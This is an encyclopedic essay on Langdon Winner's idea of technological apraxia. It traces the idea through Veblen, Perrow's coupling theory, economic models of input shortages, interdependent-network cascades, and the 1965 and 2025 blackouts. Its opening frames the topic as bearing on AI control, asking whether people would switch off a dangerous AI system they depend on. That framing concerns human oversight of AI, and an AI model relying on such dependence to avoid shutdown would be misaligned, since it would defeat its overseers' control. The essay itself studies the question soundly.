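# Technological apraxia: whether systems that society depends on, including AI, can still be switched off

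## What did Langdon Winner mean by apraxia?

Technological apraxia is the American political theorist Langdon Winner's term for what happens when one important part of a large technical system stops working and the whole system halts or falls into disorder. Winner introduced the term in *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought* (1977), a study of the old complaint that people have lost command of the machines and organisations they built. The idea bears on whether a society can still switch off something it has come to depend on, such as an electricity grid. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case, because some plans for keeping AI safe assume that people can always turn a dangerous system off. If Winner's argument holds, it gives a reason to doubt that they would, even when the switch works.

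Winner was born in 1944, took his degrees in political science at Berkeley and later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, according to *Langdon Winner*, an entry in the online wiki Monoskop. He wrote *Autonomous Technology* as a political theorist teaching among engineers, so the book contains a good deal about Hobbes and Marx and very few measurements.

### The passage

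Winner uses "apraxia" to mean the condition in which one "significant link" in a technical system stops working and the rest of the system either halts too or is "thrown into chaos". He considers it a constant danger in large networks of interconnected artificial parts. He introduces the term after listing features of modern technical systems, including their size, their division into specialised parts and their central control. He remarks that he has avoided inventing terms up to that point, but he thinks this condition deserves its own name.

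Winner took the word from medicine, where it means an inability to perform coordinated movements. A patient with apraxia may have sound muscles and normal sensation but still be unable to button a coat. The comparison suits electricity supply rather well. During a blackout, most of a city's lamps, lifts and pumps are undamaged, as are most of the power stations, but the coordination needed to supply electricity has been lost.

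Winner's two examples are the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast, which he presents as an accident, and the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war, which he presents as a deliberate intervention. He finds their lessons "sobering". In 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and refused to ship to the United States and some of its allies. They interrupted a vital supply on purpose, but they were outside the countries that depended on it, chose the timing, and meant to cause harm. The case therefore shows more about what happens to a country that has made no preparations than about what happens when a country decides for itself to give something up.

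Some sixty pages later, Winner treats the energy crisis quite differently, as one of the ways large systems win support for their own growth. He complains that power companies spend millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while also "trumpeting the dire perils" of the crisis, and he expects the public to end up paying for the expansion. He does not compare the two treatments, but they are compatible, since a shortage can be painful and also useful to the people who sell the remedy. Still, anyone who argues from the fear of breakdown has to consider that people who benefit from that fear may have encouraged it.

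Winner writes that planners and administrators regard apraxia with "worshipful awe", and that critics sense in it the "ultimate barrier to any attempt to arrange things differently". He says that people who take the danger seriously come to feel morally obliged to keep every major system running, and see tampering by non-experts as malicious.

He then compares apraxia to the state of nature in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes argued that without a sovereign people would live in a war of all against all, and that this prospect gives them reason to obey almost any government that can prevent it. Apraxia plays the same role in the theory Winner is describing, as the horror that people must avoid at all costs. Winner does not discuss the fact that Hobbes's argument requires only a vivid expectation of collapse, even if no collapse ever happens. The argument also depends on how bad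 life without a sovereign would be. John Locke thought that life would be much more bearable, and he drew much weaker conclusions about obedience. Someone could likewise answer an argument from apraxia by questioning how bad apraxia would be.

### Veblen's interlocking industry

Winner does not claim to have originated the underlying worry. He finds it in Marx, and he credits the economist Thorstein Veblen with the first statement close to his own. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen described industry as a mass of mechanical processes so balanced that each part can work properly only if all the others do. He had already written in *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904) that no process in the mechanical industries is "self-sufficing", because each follows some processes and precedes others, and must adapt to them. In the later book he also argued that the system as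 a whole tolerates less maladjustment with every advance in specialisation and standardisation.

Veblen feared sabotage, by which he meant a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency" by industrialists and financiers. In this sense, a firm sabotages industry when it runs its plant below capacity to keep prices up. Veblen regarded this as ordinary business, but he warned that the day might be near when even the usual amount of it would bring the whole industrial system to "a fatal collapse".

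Winner makes a weaker claim than Veblen but is gloomier about what follows from it. Veblen says every part depends on all the others, while Winner speaks only of a *significant* link, which is easier to believe. Veblen's book ends with a paper titled "A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians", about engineers taking over the direction of industry from its owners. Veblen found such a reorganisation thinkable because the people who keep an interlocking system going can also stop it, which gives them great power over it. The critics in Winner's passage conclude from the same interlocking that reorganisation is out of the question. Interlocking alone cannot lead to both conclusions, since it also matters who can stop the system and who suffers when it stops.

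### How a society comes to depend on a system

Winner builds up to apraxia through several simpler ideas, and electricity, to which he often returns himself, shows how they fit together.

Modern technology, on his account, works by dividing a job into narrow tasks and then joining the pieces up again. A household that lights itself with candles does the whole job in one room. A grid spreads the job over mines, boilers, turbines, transformers, transmission lines and control rooms, none of which gives any light by itself. The parts have to meet one another's specifications, and in the case of electricity they have to do so from moment to moment, because generation must match use. Hence the need for a centre that directs the rest. Hence also the need for constant upkeep. A forest is complex too, but it looks after itself, whereas people have to watch and repair anything they have put together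 artificially. Winner adds an observation from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, one of his main sources: separate electrical networks do not stay separate for long, because running them apart costs more. The wholes that could fail therefore keep getting larger. (Joining networks also lets one region lend power to another in trouble, a benefit that Winner passes over here.)

Winner distinguishes interdependence from plain dependence, which he thinks people confuse when they say that everyone in a modern society depends on everyone else. A family may rely on the electricity company for most of what it does in a day, but the company could lose that family and "scarcely notice it". As he puts it, "not every plug and not every socket is essential to the network". The parts that plan or steer the whole matter more than those with a small routine task. He suggests sorting parts by whether everything,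 many things or only a few things depend on them.

This ranking gives some content to the word "significant" in his definition. If a significant link just means one whose failure stops the system, then it is true by definition that losing a significant link stops the system. This becomes a claim about the world only when someone can identify the significant links beforehand, by their position in the network, and then say what their loss would do. Winner begins to do this in his remarks about steering and the centre. He does not ask why some failures spread and others stay local, a question that the sociologist Charles Perrow later took up under the name of coupling.

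Apraxia also rests on what Winner calls the technological imperative, which he defines in an earlier chapter: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." He says there is nothing occult in this, because anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must also supply whatever the means requires. Some requirements are instrumental, as when a device needs other devices and trained people before it will work. Others are economic, such as energy, materials, labour and information. New techniques can also create scarcities where none existed, and Winner points out that there was no shortage of hearts before surgeons could transplant them.

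Under this imperative, an electric lamp requires wire, a power station, coal and a railway to bring the coal. The imperative also takes on a moral tone. On this reasoning, a society that has chosen to rely on electrical apparatus for the basic activities of life must build as many power plants as it needs, and anyone who objects looks malicious, stupid or mad. People do not always know everything a technology will require when they choose it, and Winner compares having a technology to having a child.

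The Society Pages, a sociology website, presents the technological imperative as Winner's name for our dependence on technology, with cars and electricity as examples. That reading is natural, but it blurs two different relations. The imperative concerns what the electric grid requires from society, while dependence concerns what society needs from the grid. The imperative alone is conditional: if you want electric light, you must supply the coal. A society that could do without electric light could decline both. Once it can't do without the light, it has to meet the grid's requirements. Apraxia matters here because the prospect of a breakdown persuades people that they can't do without the technology.

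A few pages after the apraxia passage, Winner lists the main assertions he finds in the critics of technological society. The first is that people have fallen into an "extreme and even pathological dependence" on their own artefacts. He traces a related thought to Rousseau, who held that metalworking and farming had ended an earlier freedom because metalworkers now needed others to feed them. In this account, people gave up their freedom without being forced, by tying their lives to one another's work. Winner describes people today as tied to systems of transport, communication, production, energy and food "for which there are no readily available alternatives".

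Those last words matter to the argument because people can use a thing every day without depending on it in a troubling sense, if something else would do nearly as well. Dependence can be measured by how much people lose, and for how long, when a system goes away and they turn to the best substitute they have. That might be a rival product, an older version, a manual procedure or going without. A hospital with a diesel generator may use as much electricity as one without, but it depends much less on the grid. Winner offers no such measure. He treats the lack of alternatives as a general fact about modern life, though it could differ between systems and change from year to year.

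### Two claims in one passage

The page on apraxia contains two claims that are easy to read as one. The *breakdown claim* is that losing a significant part of a system society depends on brings the whole to a halt. The *barrier claim* is that fear of such a breakdown makes it practically impossible to stop or dismantle the system on purpose. Winner moves from one to the other within a few sentences. Spelled out, with electricity as the system, the step looks something like this:

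1. People rely on the electricity supply for the necessities of life.
2. If a significant link in the supply fails, the whole supply stops or falls into chaos.
3. If the supply stops, the result is disaster, because no adequate substitute is ready.
4. Stopping or rearranging the supply on purpose would break significant links, and would do the same harm as an accident.
5. The people who could order such a stop believe all this, and they put avoiding the disaster ahead of any reason they have for stopping.
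6. So, in practice, nobody will stop or rearrange the supply on purpose.

Premise 2 contains the breakdown claim, and line 6 is the barrier claim. Winner never sets the argument out this way, but the conclusion does not follow without something like premises 3 to 5.

Winner himself softens the talk of disaster later in the book. He writes that a society that refuses to support the growth of its crucial systems risks outcomes ranging from "utterly bad service, at a minimum" through a lower standard of living to social chaos and a more primitive form of life. A society may well put up with bad service for the sake of something it cares about, so the mildest of these outcomes can't support an argument that depends on disaster.

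Premise 4, which equates a planned stop with an accident, looks like the weakest. An accident comes without warning and may hit everything at once, whereas a government that wants to shut down part of a grid can pick a mild spring night, go district by district, and wait until hospitals have fuelled their generators. Winner mentions accident and intervention in the same sentence without comparing them, and his one example of intervention is an embargo, which its organisers had good reason to make painful.

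Premise 5 is about belief, so the barrier claim could be true even where the breakdown claim is false. Officials who are convinced that the lights will go out for good will not switch a system off, even if they are wrong. The breakdown claim could also be true where the barrier claim is false, since people might stop a system even though the damage would be as bad as they fear, because of a war or because carrying on looked worse. The two claims therefore need different evidence. Blackouts and other failures bear on the breakdown claim. Testing the barrier claim requires looking at decisions, particularly in cases where people had both a reason to stop a system and the power to do it.

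Winner writes in the book that if large systems could no longer plan ahead and control what they depend on, apraxia would become "endemic" and society would move to a different sort of technological development. He adds that most people can only picture such a move as going "backward", and that critics are accused of wanting to return to the stone age. In this passage, the limits of what people can imagine are as much an obstacle to change as what would happen to the grid.

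### Whose argument is it?

Winner says that he is assembling this theory from earlier writers, among them Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse, and extending it where that seems useful. *Reframing Technocracy*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, likewise describes him as updating and refining their argument. He cautions that the theory identifies a tendency and does not fully describe any existing society. In the apraxia passage, he coins and defines the term himself, but presents the "ultimate barrier" as something that critics *sense*.

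Still, in the last chapter he comes close to making the barrier claim himself. He writes that people whose existence depends on artificial systems they neither understand nor control "are not at liberty to change those systems in any way whatsoever". He also quotes the chemist Glenn Seaborg's reassurance that technology, as a human construction, can be "torn down, augmented and modified at will". Winner calls the idea that it could all be taken apart at any time "almost pure fantasy". Yet he then proposes that people unplug some systems for a while to learn what they do, which would make little sense if he thought the barrier was absolute.

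Later scholars have discussed that proposal, which he named epistemological Luddism. After the Society for Social Studies of Science gave Winner its Bernal Prize in 2020, jointly with Sharon Traweek, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann published a response to his prize lecture that traces the idea to the political and artistic modernism of the twentieth century. Monoskop also lists six reviews of the book from its own time, in journals ranging from *Isis* to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Apraxia seems to have received less attention than the imperative or the Luddism, and Winner did little to start an empirical debate about it. When he contrasts the theory with the ordinary view of technology as a tool, he suggests that one might test the two against the federal budget or the consumer's dollar, but says that such tests are not his present purpose.

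### Practical necessity in 1980

Three years later, Winner approached the barrier differently in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980). The essay asks, among other things, whether some technologies require a particular arrangement of power. Plato thought a ship at sea must have one captain and an obedient crew. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways could not have run safely without a hierarchy of managers. Winner points out that "required" in such arguments means practical necessity, not logical necessity. Nothing in the concept of a railway rules out running it by committee, but people think the trains would crash.

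Winner is less interested in whether they are right than in how their argument affects other arguments. He observes that in societies built on large technical systems, moral reasons that do not rest on practical necessity come to look "obsolete" and "idealistic". Somebody who appeals to liberty, justice or equality is told that this is no way to run a railway. The need to keep crucial systems working smoothly has tended "to eclipse other sorts of moral and political reasoning". This is premise 5 again, which ranks continuity above every other reason. The Daedalus essay puts it more carefully than the book did, because it treats the obstacle as a habit of deliberation that people could in principle drop.

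Winner's main illustration is nuclear power. If the industry began to recycle plutonium as fuel, thieves or terrorists might steal some, and the legal scholar Russell Ayres had argued that after a theft the case for "turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. Searches, wiretaps and informers would follow, each with a sound practical reason behind it. A society can weigh these consequences and refuse the plants before anyone builds them. Once they are built, Winner says, people readily find justifications for adapting social life to the technology's requirements, and those who cannot accept the requirements are dismissed as dreamers and fools. He concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense as long as human beings make and maintain the systems.

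Near the end he returns to Plato's ship. It may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea, but when it is out of service at the dock, it needs only a caretaker. So the need for command and obedience lasts only while the system is running. A ship is easy to lay up because its crew can live ashore, but people who depend on a power grid can do without it only if they have a substitute in the meantime.

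## When does the loss of one part stop a whole system?

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, is about why some failures spread and others stay local, the question Winner left open. Economists have since worked out how much output a country loses when an important input runs short, and physicists have modelled how failures pass between networks that rely on each other. Together, this work gives a fairly good idea of when the breakdown claim would be true.

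### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Perrow calls systems with little interactive complexity linear. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one.

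*Tight coupling* means that a process has very little slack. In *Accidents, Normal* (about 2001), an encyclopedia entry that restates the theory, Perrow lists the signs. The steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare supplies, equipment and staff are scarce, and the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can often find a substitute nobody planned for.

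The two properties can occur separately. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because engineers can understand what broke but can't stop the failure from spreading to other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and students can take their courses in a different order. Assembly lines are linear and fairly loosely coupled. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that in such systems serious accidents are inevitable, though rare. Small failures occur all the time in anything people build. In a complex system, a few of them will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening.

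Perrow calls the accident at Three Mile Island a system accident. There were four failures, three of which had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

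Adding safety devices does not always make a system safer, because each one is another part that can fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the coolant in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Engineers had installed it as an extra safety feature. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) cite this case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and accept Perrow's argument about backups, but they think he gave up too early, because engineers can also remove coupling from a design. Air traffic control is safe, in their view, because its designers divided the sky into sectors that hardly interact, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. They say simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though tightly coupled designs often do more and do it more efficiently.

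Perrow concedes much of this. He himself gives air traffic control as an example of a system that became less tightly coupled, and he writes that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. Tight coupling is therefore partly a choice by designers and owners, often made to save money, and two systems of the same size can differ in it. Winner's account leaves little room for this because it ties the danger to size, specialisation and central control.

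Programmers had feared that computers would misread the date when the year 2000 began. Cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and numerous power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. This was a weak test of whether failures spread, because people had repaired a great deal beforehand and everyone was watching for problems. Even so, Perrow concluded that the world "is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought", and that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. If he is right, a breakdown can stop an entire power plant without stopping the rest of the country.

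Perrow and Winner also differ in the kind of harm they have in mind. Perrow fears the radioactivity a nuclear plant might release, whereas Winner is thinking of what people lose when the electricity stops. Fear of breakdown therefore leads Perrow towards shutting the system down. He wanted to abandon nuclear power altogether, and granted that the economic dislocation would be "serious" but thought it might be better than contaminating a populated area. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of the book (1985) called his treatment of economic consequences "vague and superficial", which seems fair, because he gives reasons to expect failures but no way to estimate the effects of going without whatever failed.

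### What a missing input costs

Economists usually begin from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For an efficient economy,

$$d\log Y=\lambda_i\,d\log A_i$$

where $Y$ is total output, $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that producer's sales as a share of GDP. In words, the loss equals the input's share times the size of the cut. If an industry's sales come to 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, output falls by about 0.04%. The reasoning behind the theorem is that in an efficient economy buyers pay for the last unit of anything exactly what that unit adds to output, so the price already measures the damage from losing a little of it. For a small enough shock, nothing else about the industry matters.

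Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Hulten's theorem gives implausible results for large shocks. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that losing half of either would do about the same damage. The theorem is a first-order approximation, exact only for tiny changes. The last kilowatt-hour a city buys may light an empty corridor, while the first ones run the water pumps. As supply shrinks, each further unit lost is worth more than the one before, so the normal price understates the loss.

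How quickly the value climbs depends on the elasticity of substitution, $s$, which measures how readily users replace one input with others when its relative price rises. At $s=1$, the input's share of total spending stays constant whatever happens to its supply. Below 1, a shortage raises the price so much that users spend a larger share on the input while getting less of it. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

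Take an input with a 4% share, and suppose that half of it disappears while everything else stays the same. Baqaee and Farhi derive a formula for an economy in which workers cannot move between industries. With a share $a$ and a remaining fraction $x$ of the input, it becomes

$$\frac{Y}{\bar Y}=\left[(1-a)+a\,x^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is normal output. The following figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any actual industry.

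With $s=0.5$, the inner exponent is $(0.5-1)/0.5=-1$, and $0.5^{-1}=2$. The bracket is $0.96+0.04\times 2=1.04$. The outer exponent is also $-1$, so output is $1/1.04\approx 96.2\%$ of normal, a loss of 3.8%.

With $s=0.1$, the inner exponent is $-9$, and $0.5^{-9}=512$. The bracket is now $0.96+0.04\times 512=21.44$. Raising that to the power $-1/9$ gives 0.711, a loss of 29%.

The formula's exponents can't be used at $s=1$, but as $s$ approaches 1 the result approaches $x^a=0.5^{0.04}=0.973$, a loss of 2.7%. Hulten's theorem gives the same loss for a shock of this size. (Multiplying 4% by 50% gives only 2%. The theorem's figure is higher because it uses logarithms, and a halving is larger in logarithms than as a percentage.) As $s$ approaches zero, output falls in proportion to the scarcest input, and the loss approaches 50%.

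| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output if 10% of the input goes | If 25% goes | If 50% goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 29% |
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The row for 0.1 is the most worrying. Losing a tenth of such an input has so little effect that a country would find it hard to tell the input apart from one that is easy to replace, but losing half of it cuts output by nearly a third. A history of small interruptions that caused little trouble is therefore poor evidence about the effects of a large one.

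The breakdown claim, though, is often about a link that fails completely, and the formula needs care in that case. If the elasticity is 1 or less, the formula gives zero output once the input is entirely gone, whereas an elasticity of 2 would reduce output by about 8%. The zero result comes from assuming that the elasticity stays the same down to the last unit, and it has absurd implications. Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity between kinds of consumer goods at 0.9, so the complete loss of any one kind, however frivolous, would reduce output to nothing. Taken literally, this would prove Winner right about almost everything. In reality, people left with none of something may find that they can manage without it, or that they can't, and we can't tell which from how they respond to ordinary price changes.

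The formula is more informative for partial losses, and low elasticities are not unusual. Baqaee and Farhi model 88 US industries using an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and bought-in materials and only 0.001 between one material and another, in line with earlier estimates. In their model, a large cut to oil and gas reduces output more than an equal cut to any other industry, even though oil and gas is not the largest. The same cut to retail trade, which has a similar share of sales, does far less damage.

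Part of the reason is that almost every firm uses oil and gas. In a simplified version of the model with a single energy input, if only some firms use energy, consumers can partly avoid the effects of a shortage by buying from the firms that don't. If all firms use energy to the same degree, switching between products doesn't help, so the consumers' elasticity drops out of the equation. Veblen's picture of industry, in which every process depends on others, is most accurate for inputs like these.

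Baqaee and Farhi also apply the theory to the 1970s oil crisis, Winner's example of apraxia by intervention. Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, as one would expect of something hard to replace. They estimate that production fell 13% short of its earlier trend. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output with the 1972 share. With the average of the two shares, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%, nearly three times as much.

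The correction is large, but the corrected loss is still well under 1% of world output. The calculation leaves out knock-on effects on employment and investment, and the shortage fell unevenly, so some importing countries must have suffered a good deal more than the world total suggests. Even so, the loss hardly looks like a whole system coming to a halt, and Winner's example works better as a case of an expensive shortage.

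All these results concern whole industries, not single firms. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry are mostly substitutes for one another, even where the industries themselves are not. If Walmart closed, its customers would go to other shops. A loss is much worse when it takes out every supplier of the same good or service.

### Sudden and slow losses

The elasticity of substitution rises as users have more time to adjust. On the day a fuel stops arriving, a factory can do little except turn down its furnaces. Within a few months it may have found another supplier, and in a few years it can replace the furnaces.

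In Baqaee and Farhi's model, the loss is also much smaller if workers can move to where the shortage is. Suppose the input with a 4% share has no substitute, but people can supply it by a clumsier method that takes twice as much labour. If workers have to stay where they are, they produce only half as much of the input, and total output falls by half. If they can move freely, with the same technology and the same need for the input, output becomes $1/(0.96+0.04\times 2)$ of normal, a loss of 3.8%. The share of the workforce supplying the input rises from 4% to a little under 8%, and the rest of the economy shrinks slightly.

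Baqaee and Farhi consider immobile labour the more realistic assumption just after a shock and free movement better suited to the medium and long run, though the speed of adjustment varies from case to case. A sudden stop can therefore do many times as much damage as a gradual one of the same size, a prediction later tested when Germany lost Russian gas in 2022. Winner's argument treats a planned shutdown as equivalent to an accident, and this difference makes that step look even weaker. A government that announces a closure years ahead gives people time to build up the replacement, provided that one exists, even a clumsy one.

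### When two networks depend on each other

In the economic model, an input shrinks by a given amount and then stays at that level. Winner's word "chaos" suggests a failure that causes further failures. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) showed how this could happen between two networks. In its example, power stations need a communication network to control them, and that network's computers need electricity from the power stations.

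In the model, both networks have the same number of nodes, which random links connect. Each node in network A depends on one particular node in network B, and that node depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The cascade begins when some nodes in A fail at random:

1. The partners of the failed nodes in B fail as well.
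2. The losses break A into pieces, and nodes that are cut off from the largest cluster stop working.
3. The partners of those nodes in B stop too. B has different wiring, so it breaks up in different places.
4. The nodes now cut off in B take down their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

The mathematics follows the same steps. Let $p$ be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure. If a fraction $x$ of a network's nodes survives at random, let $g(x)$ be the proportion of those survivors that still belong to the largest cluster. For two randomly wired networks with an average of $k$ links per node, $g$ satisfies $g=1-e^{-kxg}$, and each round of the cascade replaces $x$ with $p\,g(x)$. The cascade ends when

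$$x=p\,g(x).$$

If $p$ is at least $2.4554/k$, this equation has a solution above zero, and part of the system keeps working. Below that threshold, the only solution is zero and the whole system stops. A single network of the same kind keeps working in part until $p$ falls to $1/k$.

A single network with four links per node keeps a large working cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed, but a pair of such networks collapses once 39% have failed. If 35% fail, solving the equation shows that the cascade stops with 46% of the nodes still working. If 40% fail, successive rounds leave 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34% working, and the decline continues until nothing works. At the threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work, and any further damage reduces that to zero. In a single network, however, the largest cluster shrinks gradually as the damage grows. Physicists call a gradual change like this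 a second-order transition and a sudden one, such as a liquid boiling, a first-order transition.

Well-connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues therefore conclude that making each network sturdier in isolation may not make the combination sturdier. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper, gives an example involving power stations and the servers that control them, in which the failure of one station leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

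This is as close as any of these theories comes to Winner's definition of apraxia. But the result depends on leaving out most of what keeps real networks running. In the model, a node either works perfectly or not at all, and nobody repairs anything. Each node has one partner and no alternative, so the elasticity of substitution is effectively zero. A town cut off from the main grid loses power even if it has its own generator.

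Storage matters particularly because it delays the failure of systems that depend on a lost supply. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery power fails only if the grid is still down eight hours later, and by then engineers may have restored it. The model does not specify how long each round lasts, so it cannot represent this delay. In the model, cascades take many rounds when the damage is close to the threshold. Operators might have time to step in if each round took hours, but not if each took a fraction of a second. Perrow's idea of coupling distinguishes these two cases.

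Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later relaxed one of the assumptions in *Interdependent networks*, observing that only some nodes in a real power network depend on the communication network, and vice versa. They varied the share of dependent nodes and found that strong dependence still leads to abrupt collapse, while under weak dependence the working part shrinks gradually. Failures pass back and forth between the networks in both cases. For two similar, well-connected networks in which all of B depends on A, collapse becomes abrupt once more than about 21% of A depends on B. A few independent power stations would therefore not be enough to make the decline gradual. Roughly four-fifths of the stations would have to be able to run without the communication network.

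Geography may make linked networks more fragile. Parshani and colleagues let any node link to any other, but pipes and cables mostly connect places that are near each other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports the same kind of experiment on two square grids in which nodes link only to their neighbours. A single grid holds together until about 41% of its nodes have failed, but two grids that depend on each other completely collapse after about 17% fail. Linked grids collapse abruptly at any level of dependence above zero, so the reassuring result about weak dependence does not hold for every layout. How much a city should worry still depends on repairs and batteries, which these models leave out.

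### What to ask about a particular system

Whether the loss of one part stops a whole system depends on how replaceable the part is, how long it takes to replace, and how many functions fail together without it. Someone who knew all three for a city's electricity supply could say roughly what a stoppage would do, but knowing only that the whole city uses electricity would not be enough.

How easily a part can be replaced depends on how much is lost and what is lost. As the worked example shows, people might cope easily with a 10% shortage but be helpless without half the supply. One power station is usually easy to replace with another, but the transmission lines they all share are not.

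The time it takes to replace a part has to be compared with how long stocks last and how much warning people have. If a transformer takes two weeks to repair, buildings with a month's fuel for their generators can keep running, but a hospital with two days' fuel will run out well before the repair is finished.

A count of the functions that fail together has to include their substitutes, which may depend on the same part. Two rival AI services may go down in the same hour if both rent their computers from the same cloud supplier, and then neither can replace the other. A hospital's generator is a good substitute for the grid only if the pumps at the fuel depot don't run on mains electricity.

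## Does society freeze when a vital system fails?

The blackout of November 1965, Winner's example of apraxia by accident, began with a single relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River in Ontario. The relay was designed to disconnect a power line if something went wrong with the line. At 5:16 p.m. it disconnected one of the five lines carrying power north to Toronto. The load shifted to the other four and exceeded the limits set on their relays, which disconnected all four lines within about two and a half seconds. The power then surged south into New York State.

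The Federal Power Commission (1965) reported that almost the whole north-eastern corner of the United States was dark by 5:28 p.m. About 30 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for a few minutes and others for more than half a day.

Most of the electrical equipment was intact, but engineers could not simply switch it back on, because a large steam power station needs electricity for its pumps and fans before it can start. Few utilities had installed a separate supply for this, because they had not thought it credible that a whole system would lose power and its connections to its neighbours at the same moment. One Boston power station had to draw electricity from a naval shipyard. At a five-acre substation in Brooklyn, crews checked the switches one by one because the panel that showed which ones had tripped had no power. The blackout affected only part of a grid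 that covered 39 states, and the rest of the grid worked normally.

The blackout stopped some services, while others kept running on backup or improvised power. In New York, the power failure stranded more than 600,000 passengers on about 600 subway trains, and ten thousand of them were still on the trains at midnight. Boston's subway had its own generators and kept running. Some 855 hospitals lost mains power. Nearly all those outside New York City had some standby supply, but fewer than half of the city's 150 or so had enough, and the police and fire services brought portable generators to others. The Federal Power Commission knew of no patient who had died as a result. At LaGuardia Airport, staff lit one runway with a water pump's generator and used the radios of parked aircraft to talk to pilots in the air. There, 240 planes landed before the power came back.

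Telephones worked in most places, and up to half of the region's radio stations had auxiliary power, so people could follow the news on car and battery-powered radios. Time's *The Northeast* reported two deaths, one from a fall down a staircase and one from a heart attack after climbing ten flights. It also reported about a quarter as many arrests as on a normal night. Volunteers directed traffic. The worst disorder was at a Massachusetts prison, where 320 inmates rioted. Early estimates put the economic loss at about $100 million, though the Commission would not vouch for the figure. The Commission attributed the calm partly to mild weather and a bright moon.

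New York had only five reports of looting during the 1965 blackout, according to cultureNOW's *Blackout of November 1965*, but looting was widespread when the city lost power again in 1977. A third major blackout, in 2003, passed peacefully, and Slate's *Where Have All the Looters Gone?* (2003) attributed the difference from 1977 to the city's improved condition. That explanation is hard to prove from three blackouts, but the different outcomes show that losing electricity alone can't determine whether order holds.

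### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The 49 experts who investigated found no single cause, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The immediate problem was high voltage, which makes generators disconnect themselves to avoid damage. Some of the generators that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more of them disconnected. The first of three large groups of generators in Spain disconnected at 12:32:57. Within 24 seconds, the peninsula had separated from the grids of France and Morocco.

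Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic defences then cut off some customers, the usual response to a power shortage, but this could not correct the excess voltage. This was tight coupling in Perrow's sense. The rest of the European grid carried on as normal, however, apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of south-west France.

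The grids recovered faster than the scale of the collapse might suggest. Portugal finished restoring its transmission network at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

None of Spain's emergency medical services had a plan for a blackout, so they had to improvise, Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackout in Spain*, using press coverage, government information and staff testimony. Mobile networks became overloaded or failed as the batteries at their masts ran down. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Some services still had old analogue radios, but staff often did not know how to use them. Managers suspended non-urgent journeys, and crews waiting at hospitals plugged their ambulances into the hospital generators. Patients whose home oxygen machines or ventilators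 had stopped went to hospital, where some staff set aside areas for them. At least one patient died when a home ventilator failed. Because the testimony was collected quickly, it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often each problem occurred.

The authorities attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of these deaths were from carbon monoxide poisoning or fires caused by what people used in place of mains power, so an untested substitute can be more dangerous than going without electricity.

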